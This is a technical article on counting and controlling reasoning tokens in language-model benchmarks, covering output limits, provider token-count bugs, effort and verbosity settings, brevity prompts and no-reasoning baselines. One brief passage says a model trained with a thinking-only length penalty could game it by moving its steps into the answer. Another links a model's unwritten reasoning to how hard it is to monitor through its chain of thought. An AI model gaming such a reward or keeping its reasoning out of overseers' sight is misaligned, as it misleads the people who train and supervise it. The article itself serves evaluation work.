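| 4 | 4,060 | 36 | incomplete | 6, an intermediate result | wrong |

The model gave a wrong answer only to question 2. It ran out of tokens before answering questions 3 and 4, so nobody knows what it would have answered.

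The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a model finishes 85 of 100 questions, gets 68 of them right and hits the token limit on the other 15. If the tester counts the unfinished questions as wrong, the score is 68%. If the tester drops them, it is 80%, which probably overstates the model's accuracy because models tend to reason longer on harder questions. If the model would have got all 15 right with more tokens, its score without the limit would be 83%. Running the 15 questions again with a higher limit would show how many it can answer correctly. Some benchmarks set a tight limit on purpose, in which case 68% is the correct result, but the limit has to be published with it.

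The logs usually show when a response was cut off. OpenAI's API sets `status` to "incomplete" and gives `max_output_tokens` as the reason. Anthropic's sets `stop_reason` to "max_tokens", and Google's newer interface also uses the status "incomplete". When Claude works with tools, each request has its own limit, so the tester has to check every request in the task. It is safer to also compare the number of generated tokens with the limit, because these labels can fail. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user found that cut-off responses from GPT-5 never included a reason, although those from GPT-5 mini did.

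OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer, and then adjusting. A generous limit does not in itself cost more. An answer in the forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* explains that users pay for the tokens a model generates, not for the unused allowance. Anthropic also suggests lowering the effort setting when responses hit the limit, but this is a poor remedy for a benchmark because it changes the configuration under test.

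### Missing and wrong counts

A model may have reasoned even if its reasoning-token count is missing. In the 2026 user report *Batch Prediction*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned no count of thought tokens for jobs in batch mode, although the responses contained thought signatures. A script that fills empty fields with zero would record that the model used no reasoning tokens. If the total token count is available, the tester can try to estimate the reasoning tokens by subtracting the input, answer and any tool-use tokens.

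Reported reasoning-token counts can also be coarse. The user who found the missing reasons in GPT-5's responses saw counts of 0, 64 and 128. With a limit of 63 tokens, the count was 0 and the model gave no answer. The 1,024 reasoning tokens in OpenAI's own example are also a multiple of 64. Such rounding hardly matters when a model writes thousands of reasoning tokens, but it matters to a tester who wants to confirm that a model wrote none. Logs from the later GPT-5.6 contain counts such as 11 and 13, so they do not seem to be rounded.

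A more serious error became public in July 2026, when the operator of ChessBench, a benchmark in which language models play chess against each other, started the thread *Gpt-5.6* on OpenAI's forum. ChessBench asks for one move at a time. For one of these moves, GPT-5.6 Terra's usage figures listed 21,064 reasoning tokens and 466,818 output tokens, although the answer was the four characters "d1d4" and the limit was 128,000 tokens.

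Users in the thread worked out what was probably happening. GPT-5.6 returned its reasoning in several items of around 512 tokens each, and the output count seemed to add the running total again at every item. For *R* reasoning tokens in *k* items of equal size and a visible answer of *V* tokens, this gives

$$\text{reported output} = V + R + \frac{R(k+1)}{2}$$

where the correct figure is just *V* + *R*. A second user tested the formula with a response that had 3,624 reasoning tokens in 7 items. Counting the four-character answer as 4 tokens, the formula gives 4 + 3,624 + 14,496 = 18,124, exactly the number the API had returned.

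The reasoning count appeared to be right. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both stopped at 4,096 reasoning tokens, but the output count was 4,096 for GPT-5.5 and 18,586 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Timing also supported the reasoning count. The worst ChessBench call would have run at about 2,000 tokens per second if its output count were correct, while the reasoning counts gave between 60 and 92 tokens per second for all 715 calls.

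According to ChessBench's operator, OpenAI charged for the inflated number, and the bill for GPT-5.6 was about nine times too high. OpenAI's staff asked for details and escalated the case but did not confirm the cause. In *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, another user reported a charge for 16 million output tokens on a single call whose reasoning had stopped at 128,000. This fits the same explanation, because 128,000 tokens make 250 items of 512, and adding up the running totals after each item gives 16.06 million.

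All of this comes from users' own logs, but several people reproduced it independently. Anyone running a benchmark who took GPT-5.6's output count at face value would have concluded that it wrote far more than GPT-5.5. Benchmarkers can detect the problem by subtracting the reasoning tokens and the visible answer's tokens from the output count, then investigating any response with a large remainder.

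### Can outsiders check the hidden count?

That test compares two of the provider's own numbers. It can't show whether the reasoning count is correct, because the tester never sees the reasoning tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives a sample call with 2,624 reasoning tokens and an answer of a little over 300. In that call, nearly nine tenths of the billed output is text that the customer can't inspect.

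One approach, which gives that paper its title, is to estimate how long the reasoning should have been and compare the estimate with the number of reasoning tokens billed. An outsider could do this without the provider's help. But a model's reasoning can vary considerably in length even on the same question, so an estimate is better for finding a consistent excess over many calls than for disputing a single one. A new model version could also change the normal length, which an auditor could mistake for overcounting.

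*CoIn* (2025) proposes a stricter check that needs the provider's cooperation. One part checks the number of tokens, and the other checks their content.

To verify the number of hidden tokens, the system converts each one into an embedding, a vector that represents it, and builds a hash tree from the embeddings. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. The tree starts with a hash of each embedding and combines hashes in pairs until a single one remains at the top. After the provider commits to the top hash, an auditor can request a few embeddings, along with the neighbouring hashes on the way up, and recompute the top hash. If the result doesn't match, the provider has altered something. The auditor can therefore check the claimed count without reading the reasoning.

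A dishonest provider could still fill the tree with irrelevant tokens. *CoIn* therefore trains a small neural network, the "matching head", to score how well the embeddings of reasoning tokens fit with one another and with those of the answer. Low scores suggest that the provider has added irrelevant tokens.

Because the auditor looks at only a small sample, the chance of catching padding depends on how much there is. If a share *f* of the tokens is padding and the auditor picks *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one padded token is roughly

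$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 10% of the tokens are padding, 30 tokens chosen at random have about a 96% chance of including at least one padding token. The matching head must still recognise that token as out of place. This would be hard if the padding were relevant text, such as a repetition of earlier steps, because real reasoning also contains plenty of repetition. A valid tree does not prove that the model needed the tokens, or even that it wrote them.

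Most benchmark testers can't run an audit of this kind unless the provider offers it, but they can record how long each response took, as ChessBench's operator did. Speed varies with server load, so timing can reveal a tenfold error but not a 10% one.

### What public evaluators report

Artificial Analysis publishes the total output tokens for its index, which are a much better guide to generated length and cost than how long the answers look. For 1,000 questions like the one in the worked example, the total would be 4.06 million tokens for model A and 1 million for model B, correctly showing that A generates more. The total would not show that most of B's tokens were answer tokens, so a reader could not tell whether asking B for shorter answers would save much.

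Providers cut short some of Epoch AI's runs of gpt-oss. Cutting a run short lowers both its token count and its score, so a reader who doesn't know the output limit could mistake the model for an efficient but less accurate one. Evaluators can prevent this by publishing the output limit with each score, along with the median reasoning tokens per question, the median answer tokens, and the number of responses that reached the limit.

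## Shortening the answer or the reasoning, and what each does to scores

Four kinds of control can make a response shorter and cheaper: an instruction to be brief, a verbosity setting, a reasoning-effort setting and a hard token budget. People easily confuse them because of this shared effect, but they act on different parts of the output, and some reduce accuracy far more than others. Counting reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately shows which of the two a given control shortens.

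### What each control changes

A model reads an instruction to be brief, such as "answer in one sentence", before it writes anything, so the instruction can shorten the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the tester only meant the answer. "Reply with the number only" is safer than "be brief" because it refers specifically to the answer. Even then, the tester needs to compare token counts to know whether the reasoning stayed the same length.

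A verbosity setting is an API parameter that makes the answer shorter or longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* lists it separately from reasoning effort. The forum thread *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API* began with a complaint that low verbosity had no effect when reasoning was off. In the thread, a user reconstructed how the two settings reach the model. By this account, both become lines in a hidden part of the prompt. One line gives the desired verbosity of the final answer as a number from 1 to 10, and the other gives the effort as a number from 0 for "none" to 256 for "high". OpenAI's documentation does not describe this, but if it is right, the verbosity setting is a kind of brevity instruction, which the model can follow well or badly.

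Reasoning effort mainly affects the reasoning in OpenAI's models, but Anthropic says that in Claude it affects every token in the response, including explanations and tool calls, even when thinking is off. A Claude model at low effort may therefore explain less as well as reason less. Anthropic calls the setting "soft guidance" on whether to think and how deeply, so it does not guarantee a particular length. The server writes the effort value into Claude's prompt, as the forum user described for GPT-5.1.

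Software enforces a hard token budget by counting tokens and intervening at a fixed number. The most common kind of budget limits all output tokens, so reasoning can use it up before the model answers. Some older Claude models accept a budget for thinking alone. A third kind covers a whole task. Docker, whose agent software works with several providers' models, describes an Anthropic setting that caps the combined total of thinking, tool calls and output across many steps.

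| Control | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be brief | May fall | Fall |
| Verbosity setting (OpenAI) | Should stay about the same | Fall or rise |
| Effort setting (OpenAI) | Fall or rise | May change as a side effect |
| Effort setting (Claude) | Fall or rise | Fall or rise |
| Limit on all output | Stop at the limit | Get what is left |
| Budget for thinking only | Stop at the budget | Remain possible |

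### How developers train effort settings

A model does not know by nature what "low effort" means. Developers usually teach it with reinforcement learning, by telling the model the effort level and making long reasoning more expensive at the lower levels. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes a version with an explicit effort input and a penalty that grows linearly with length. In simplified form, the reward for one attempt is

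$$r = c - \lambda_e L$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token at effort level *e*. Extra tokens then pay off only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than they cost.

Suppose the penalty per 1,000 tokens is 0.02 at high effort and 0.2 at low effort, and another 2,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 75%. The gain of 0.15 is more than the added penalty at high effort (0.04) but less than the added penalty at low effort (0.4), so training favours continuing at high effort and stopping at low effort. If the model already gets a question right 99% of the time, training favours stopping at both levels, because more tokens could add at most 0.01.

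This is why an effort level does not correspond to a fixed number of tokens. According to *E1*, a paper on training such a control, a user who sets an absolute number of tokens has to know in advance how hard the problem is. The paper therefore trains the model to follow a relative amount, so that at maximum effort the length adapts to the difficulty.

Other developers train a few separate modes. In *ThinkDial*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a model first on supervised examples of each mode, then with reinforcement learning. Compared with the high mode, the medium mode used half as many tokens and lost less than 10% in performance, while the low mode used a quarter as many and lost less than 15%.

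Length rewards can also have side effects. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) trained three small Qwen3 models with rewards for shorter or longer reasoning. With the reward for short reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model at first wrote less without losing accuracy. Later in training, its average length rose again, mainly because its wrong responses got longer. With the reward for long reasoning, later growth in length tended to coincide with repeating the same steps more often, so a higher setting can produce more tokens without adding useful reasoning.

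If the penalty counts only the thinking block, a model could earn the same reward by moving its steps into the answer instead of cutting them. A tester who counted only the reasoning tokens would then see a large drop, even though the total had not fallen.

### When asking for a short answer removes the reasoning

If the cafeteria problem includes the instruction "reply with the number only", a model with a thinking block can still write that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 inside the block, then reply "9". The answer is one token long, but the reasoning before it can be as long as the problem requires.

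A model without a thinking block can write out its reasoning only in its visible text, so the instruction removes all of it. The model must then produce the number in a single forward pass, giving the tester a no-reasoning baseline they may not have intended. The same prompt can therefore greatly lower one model's benchmark score without hurting another's.

Most early research on brevity used models that write their reasoning in the answer itself. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to reason step by step and be concise on multiple-choice questions from several fields. Responses became 49% shorter on average, with a negligible effect on overall accuracy. But on mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's performance fell by about 28%. GPT-4 could apparently shorten its reasoning without omitting steps it needed.

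*Chain of Draft* (2025), by Xu and colleagues at the video-call company Zoom, went further and asked for a minimal draft of at most five words per step. These are its results on GSM8K, with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answer at once | 53.3% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Chain of thought | 95.4% | 205 |
| GPT-4o | Draft | 91.1% | 44 |
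| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Answer at once | 64.6% | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chain of thought | 95.8% | 190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Draft | 91.4% | 40 |

The drafts saved almost 80% of the tokens and kept most of the benefit of reasoning, so the model can do without much of the wording in an ordinary chain of thought. However, GPT-4o's error rate nearly doubled, from 4.6% to 8.9%. The method also depended on the worked examples. Without them, the instruction to be brief removed nearly all of the benefit of reasoning for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 65.5% with drafts, 90.4% with a normal chain of thought and 61.9% when it answered at once.

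For a model with a thinking block, a short answer usually doesn't lower the score on questions whose answer is a single number or letter. There is still some risk, since Xiong and colleagues found that an explanation in the reply could change the final choice when the reasoning contradicted itself. Many current benchmarks grade the content of a longer reply, so an answer can lose points for what it omits. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it more often left out key facts. Longer answers also have more chances to earn points, and some benchmarks correct for this. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, for example, gives length-adjusted scores for a test of medical answers.

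### Setting the length of the reasoning

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed how to control the length of a chain of thought from outside the model. They fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions paired with worked reasoning, then used a method they called budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking block once the model reaches the budget, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has so far. To lengthen it, the software replaces that marker with "Wait" when the model writes it, and the model usually continues and sometimes corrects a mistake.

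Forcing the model to continue by adding "Wait" raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems on a 30-problem exam. The gains levelled off, and adding "Wait" too many times sent the model into loops. When the prompt stated a token budget instead, the model could not count its tokens reliably enough to keep to it.

Budget forcing requires control over the tokens the model writes, so it works with open-weight models but not with the hidden reasoning of GPT or Claude. The nearest equivalent for those models is the effort setting. With it, the model ends its own reasoning and can complete the argument, whereas a forced stop may interrupt a calculation.

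The effect of reasoning effort depends heavily on the test. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports the model's accuracy at each effort setting on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, knowledge and code. Output length and accuracy rose smoothly with effort, and no score fell. On the very hard problems of MathArena Apex 2025, accuracy rose from 25.3% at the lowest setting to 65.6% at the highest. On GPQA Diamond, where accuracy was already near the maximum, it stayed about the same.

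The results were less consistent when the same model wrote software through various scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage the conversation. Each increase in effort produced more output tokens in all six combinations of scaffold and benchmark. Accuracy improved overall, but in most combinations it stalled or dipped at some intermediate setting. A tester who tried only two neighbouring settings could easily have concluded that effort made no difference to accuracy.

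In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5's scores on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, varied by 407 Elo points across its effort levels. Graders in this test compare two models' work side by side. With that gap, the highest-scoring effort level would win around 91% of direct comparisons with the lowest-scoring one. Claude used about eight times as many output tokens at max effort as at low. But effort changes all of Claude's output, so some of the advantage may come from fuller and better-presented documents rather than from better reasoning.

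### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Anyone who sorts a benchmark's responses by length will probably find that the long ones are wrong more often. This says very little about whether the extra reasoning did harm, because models write more on harder questions. Here is an invented example with 100 easy and 100 hard questions:

| | Accuracy with 1,000 reasoning tokens | Accuracy with 8,000 reasoning tokens |
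|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 95% | 97% |
| Hard questions | 25% | 45% |

Longer reasoning helps on both easy and hard questions. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens on the easy ones and 8,000 on the hard ones, its logged accuracy will be 95% for short reasoning and 45% for long reasoning. The extra length appears to lower accuracy by 50 points, although it raised accuracy on the hard questions by 20 points.

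Comparing several attempts at the same question removes this problem. *Don't Overthink it* (Hassid et al., 2025) made this comparison using open reasoning models on competition mathematics. The shortest attempt at a question was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. Hassid and colleagues therefore proposed starting several attempts in parallel, stopping when the first few finish, and taking a majority vote among those. When little computation was available, using only the first attempt to finish matched or beat a vote among all of them, with up to 40% fewer reasoning tokens.

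Even so, the result doesn't prove that cutting a long attempt short would have made it correct. A model that starts with a bad approach has to detect the failure and start over, which takes more tokens. In that case, the attempt is long because it was already going wrong. The wrong responses that kept getting longer in the Qwen3 training runs fit this explanation. Whether length causes failure or results from it matters when choosing an effort setting, but not when choosing among finished attempts.

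To measure the effect of length, a tester has to control it while keeping the questions the same. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by giving models different reasoning budgets on tasks where they expected longer reasoning to lead to worse answers. In one task, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, after being given an irrelevant statement about the probability that the apple is a certain variety. Claude models became more likely to be distracted by this statement the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distraction better but were more easily misled by problems that resembled famous puzzles. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, some relied less on study time, a sensible predictor, and more on features with little predictive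 value. Giving them worked examples largely corrected this.

These tasks show that more reasoning can cause errors, but not how often it does so on ordinary benchmarks, because researchers designed them to provoke the effect and tested models from 2025. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which gives better evidence on this, compared effort levels across several model families and found that returns diminished sharply beyond a moderate level in every family. Maximum effort reduced accuracy for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and for GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Reasoning beyond a moderate level thus seems to add little accuracy for the extra tokens in most cases and to lower it in a few.

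Some reported losses may just be noise. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which asks AI agents to train other language models, found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best at its default setting:

| Effort | Score | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15.5 ± 0.4 | 1.05 million |
| Medium | 19.7 ± 8.3 | 0.96 million |
| High | 17.2 ± 0.8 | 1.89 million |

The paper plausibly suggests that high effort scored lower than medium because the model filled its context window more often and had to condense its earlier work, which can lose details. If so, the score fell because of the reasoning's length rather than its quality. But the uncertainty of the medium score is more than three times the gap between medium and high, so the table can't establish that high effort was worse. For the later GPT-5.3 Codex, high effort scored better than medium and used 2.8 times as many tokens.

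A question's difficulty is also a poor guide to how much reasoning it needs. *To Think or Not to Think* found that changing the length of the reasoning does not necessarily change the result on the questions a model most often gets wrong. Some are too hard for the model at any length. The model may get others wrong because it lacks a fact that it cannot derive by reasoning.

### A two-by-two test

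A tester can separate the effects of answer length and reasoning effort by running the same questions four times, with full and brief answers at both low and high effort. Questions with a single number or letter as the answer work best, because a brief reply can't lose marks for missing content. The prompt for a full answer should ask for the explanation before the result, so that the explanation can affect the result.

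A tester can control the length of the answer with the verbosity setting or an instruction for OpenAI's models, but only with an instruction for Claude, because Claude's effort setting changes the answer as well as the reasoning. The output limit should be high enough that no run reaches it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer the effort level "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, so their lowest level is "low".

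These are invented results for 200 questions:

| | Full answer | Number only |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, accuracy | 70% | 62% |
| Low effort, reasoning / answer tokens | 300 / 400 | 310 / 5 |
| High effort, accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| High effort, reasoning / answer tokens | 6,000 / 350 | 5,900 / 5 |

The instruction to shorten answers left the reasoning token counts almost unchanged at both effort levels, so it affected only the answers, as intended. If the reasoning at high effort had dropped from 6,000 tokens to 3,000, the right-hand column would mix two changes, and the comparison would not isolate the effect of shorter answers.

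Next comes accuracy. A brief answer costs nothing at high effort and eight points at low effort. The interaction, which measures how far the effect of brevity depends on effort, is

$$(84 - 84) - (62 - 70) = 8 \text{ points}$$

This is probably because at low effort the model finishes part of its reasoning in the visible explanation, which the instruction removes. A tester who compared only the top left cell with the bottom right one would have found a 14-point gain and a shorter answer, and might have credited the gain to the wrong setting.

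If brevity had lowered scores by eight points at both levels, the marking would be the first thing to examine. A script that searches for the words "the answer is" may miss a bare number. The tester can check this by reading a few of the replies that changed from right to wrong.

Because all four runs use the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question. Suppose that at low effort 24 questions went from right to wrong with the brief answer, and 8 went from wrong to right. The net loss is 16 questions, or 8 points, and its standard error is

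$$\frac{\sqrt{24 + 8 - 16^2/200}}{200} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

The loss is nearly three standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 50 questions and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 5.5 points and the result would be unclear. Models' answers to the same question also vary between runs, so it is worth running each cell a few times and averaging the results for each question before comparing.

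### Comparing leaderboard entries run at different settings

Models given the same effort setting can write very different numbers of tokens. In *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, Willison gave four OpenAI models the same drawing task at every effort level. At max, GPT-6 Astra wrote 12,638 output tokens and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote 21,390. Terra wrote nearly the same number at low (2,312), medium (2,302) and high (2,486). Each figure comes from a single response, and averages over many tasks would be smoother, but the results still show that setting two models to "high" doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

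The full set of scores for one model gives a better idea of what a setting is worth. For GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis also measured how long a user waits before the answer starts. The third column below divides the gain in score at each step by the extra output tokens:

| Effort | Index score | Points per extra million tokens | Seconds before the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | – | 3.1 |
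| Medium | 52 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| High | 55 | 0.4 | 36.7 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 0.0 | 96.5 |
| Max | 57 | 0.1 | 200.4 |

The model writes between 45 and 49 tokens per second at every setting, so a wait of 200 seconds means roughly 9,000 tokens before the answer, and a wait of 3 seconds means 150 at most. The waiting times come from speed measurements, not the index tasks, so the two sets of figures don't match exactly. But they suggest that the effort setting mostly changes how much the model writes before the answer.

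With data like these for two models, a tester can compare them at the same cost, the same number of tokens or the same waiting time. Testers usually plot score against tokens for every setting of both models and look for the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on both counts. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), the newer model scored higher than the older one and used about 10% to 30% more output tokens across the effort levels. Its low and medium settings were on the frontier for tokens, although comparing the two models at the same effort label would make the newer one look less efficient.

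Published tables often mix scores from different effort settings. According to OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, each score is the maximum at any effort, so there may be no single setting that achieves them all. Taking the maximum also favours lucky runs. If five settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

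The same table lists 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, against 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude's score comes from a run at high effort because, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the testing window was too short for a run at max. The lower setting hardly matters here, since going from high to max added only 2.1 points on the previous version of the test, but it could decide the ranking of two models a few points apart.

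The version of the test affects a model's score as much as the setting does. Artificial Analysis changed its index several times in the autumn of 2026, which changed GPT-6 Astra's score even though the model stayed the same. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models were already scoring close to its maximum, and added harder tasks with documents and long projects. OpenAI's table gives Astra 61.2 on version 4.1.1, 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a score of 53 for both models. On version 5, Astra scores 57.

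That tie also shows why reports should give a token count with each score. Both models ran at max effort, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. Fable's highest setting may also be poor value. On the earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 65 points at xhigh for $2.72 per task and 66 at max for $3.76.

Suppose a leaderboard lists only one effort setting per model. If model A at medium effort beats model B at max, A is very probably the stronger model on that test, since more effort would rarely have lowered A's score by much. If A at max beats B at medium, B could still overtake A when run at max. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash gained 40 points on one benchmark between its lowest and highest settings, more than the gap between most neighbouring entries on any leaderboard.

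## Switching the reasoning off and checking that it is off

The effect of filler tokens is the difference between a model's accuracy with filler and its accuracy with no written reasoning, called the no-reasoning baseline. Reasoning in either run distorts the result, and a model may still reason a little even at its lowest effort setting.

Reasoning in a small share of responses can make filler appear to improve accuracy. In Greenblatt's tests, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, while reasoning raised it to 90.6%. If 13% of the filler responses had contained reasoning of that quality, and none of the baseline responses had, that reasoning alone would have produced the entire gain of about 6 points.

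AI companies also measure the baseline on its own. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, uses it as a rough indicator of how well people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. The more a model can do without writing anything down, the less of its reasoning it has to put in the text.

### Four ways to make a model answer at once

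The simplest way to turn reasoning off is to use the interface setting for it, if the model has one. This setting controls only the thinking block, so the model can still work through the problem in its reply. It is also hard to tell from a label such as "non-reasoning" how the tester obtained a score. For example, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists "GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)" as a separate entry, although OpenAI's guide gives "low" as that model's lowest effort level.

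A second way is to ask for the answer alone and show the model solved examples that give only the answer. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, the prompt asks for "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number". Ten solved problems come first, each as a user message followed by a reply with only the answer. This method works only if the model follows the instruction, and the examples themselves affect accuracy. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave models four-digit multiplication problems and told them to answer at once. Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% without examples and 70.3% with ten. The larger Qwen3.5-397B went from 0% to 90.6%. Ten examples can't teach a model to multiply, so the 0% probably reflects how it responded to the prompt rather than what it could calculate. The same model scored 99.3%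 on the same problems when the researchers reached it through OpenRouter instead of running it themselves. A filler run therefore has to use the same number of examples and the same server as its baseline.

Prefilling is a stricter method, in which the tester writes "Answer:" as the start of the model's reply and the model has to continue from there. This leaves no room for steps before the answer, though the model can still write something other than a number, or give a number and then correct it. A grader should accept only a number that comes directly after the prefilled word. Where an API did not allow prefilling, Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message instead. That is only a hint, since the model can still begin its reply with anything.

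The fourth way is to close the thinking block before the model can use it. The tester's software writes the opening and closing markers, with either nothing or a stock sentence between them. Like budget forcing, this works with open-weight models but not with GPT or Claude.

| Method | What it blocks | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Interface setting | The thinking block, if the server applies the setting | Steps in the reply |
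| Answer-only instruction with examples | Nothing by force | Whether the model obeys, and the effect of the examples |
| Prefilled "Answer:" | Steps in the reply before the answer | Whether a thinking block came first, and text after the answer |
| Empty or stock thinking block | Reasoning inside that block | Steps in the reply, or a restarted block |

The methods work best together. Baherwani and colleagues turned reasoning off in the interface, asked for only the number, gave ten examples and prefilled the response with "Answer:" wherever the API allowed it.

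### Placeholder reasoning

The best-known study of a prewritten thinking block is *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, by Ma, He and colleagues (2025). They filled the block with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and let the model write its solution. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and they used seven benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 (an easier mathematics competition), the mathematics part of OlympiadBench, LiveCodeBench for programming, and MiniF2F and ProofNet for formal proofs that a computer can check.

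Many of the results use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and gets *c* of them right, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. A model that solves a problem in 16 of 64 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 69%.

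With no limit on length, the placeholder version did about as well as normal reasoning on the two proof benchmarks, using less than a third of the tokens. On the other five, it scored lower on single attempts but caught up as the number of attempts, *k*, increased.

Ma and colleagues then compared the placeholder and normal versions at similar lengths. They ran the placeholder version first, then used budget forcing to cap the normal version slightly below the placeholder version's average length. On the 2023 AMC, with about 700 tokens, the placeholder version scored 51.3% on single attempts and the normal version scored 28.9%. The placeholder version was generally ahead below about 3,000 tokens, except on LiveCodeBench, where it saved few tokens. At about 3,500 tokens, the normal version was ahead again on single attempts.

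This is a fair test of how to spend 700 tokens, but it puts the normal version at a disadvantage because the model had learned to write thousands of tokens of reasoning. The cap often cut the normal version off partway, while the placeholder version usually finished its solution.

The advantage at high *k* also needs care, because pass@k counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt was right. When the researchers had to choose an answer by a vote weighted by the model's confidence, the placeholder version's lead shrank sharply on the 2025 AIME and turned into a deficit on OlympiadBench, but it barely changed on the 2024 AIME and grew on the AMC:

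| Benchmark and token budget | Any attempt correct: normal / placeholder | Chosen answer correct: normal / placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | 73.3% / 77.3% | 46.7% / 50.0% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | 40.0% / 53.7% | 30.0% / 33.3% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | 92.5% / 95.0% | 77.5% / 85.0% |
| OlympiadBench, 3,000 | 69.4% / 71.2% | 58.5% / 55.8% |

On each AIME, the difference in the last column is a single problem. The method is better suited to formal proofs, because a program can check every attempt and pick out the correct one. On MiniF2F, several placeholder attempts together solved 36.4% of the problems, while normal reasoning solved 34.8% and used about four times as many tokens.

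### Why the study does not show that reasoning is unnecessary

Ma and colleagues print full responses to a problem that asks for *xy*, given that log<sub>x</sub>(y<sup>x</sup>) = log<sub>y</sub>(x<sup>4y</sup>) = 10. The normal response has 6,099 tokens, and the placeholder response has 373, nearly all of them a derivation. The model rewrites the first equation as log<sub>x</sub>(y) = 10/x and the second as log<sub>y</sub>(x) = 5/(2y), notes that the two logarithms are reciprocals, and gets 10/x = 2y/5 and so xy = 25. This chain of thought is in the part of the output meant for the user, so a tester who counted only the thinking block would record almost no reasoning.

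The comparison is therefore between long and short reasoning. It is still useful because the normal response to this problem also reached 25 early, and the checks and numerical approximations that followed made up most of its length. Ma and colleagues accurately describe their method as skipping the explicit thinking process and going straight to the "final solution", but the paper's title is easy to misread.

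In the printed mathematics example, the normal prompt asked the model to think carefully and reason step by step, while the placeholder prompt asked for the answer "directly without any thinking process". The comparison therefore changes the instructions as well as the block. The model didn't follow the placeholder prompt's instruction, at least not literally.

A third condition, with the same stock sentence in the thinking block and "Answer:" prefilled after it, would separate the two kinds of reasoning and provide the only no-reasoning baseline. The drop from normal reasoning to the stock sentence alone would measure what the thinking block contributes, and the further drop to the prefilled version would measure what the steps in the reply contribute.

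Further results support the narrower finding. Ma and colleagues saw similar behaviour in 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on the AIME. *AdaptThink* (2025) later simplified the method by forcing the model to close its thinking block with the first token, and generated 16 responses per problem in each mode with the 7-billion-parameter model. Thinking helped notably only on challenging problems, and skipping it was often better on simple ones. This replication used a closely related model, so it is weak evidence about other model families. Like the original method, it also does not restrict the visible solution.

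The term "thinking-free" is ambiguous in the same way in *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025), where the template for a "Thinking-Free Mode" still includes an instruction to reason step by step.

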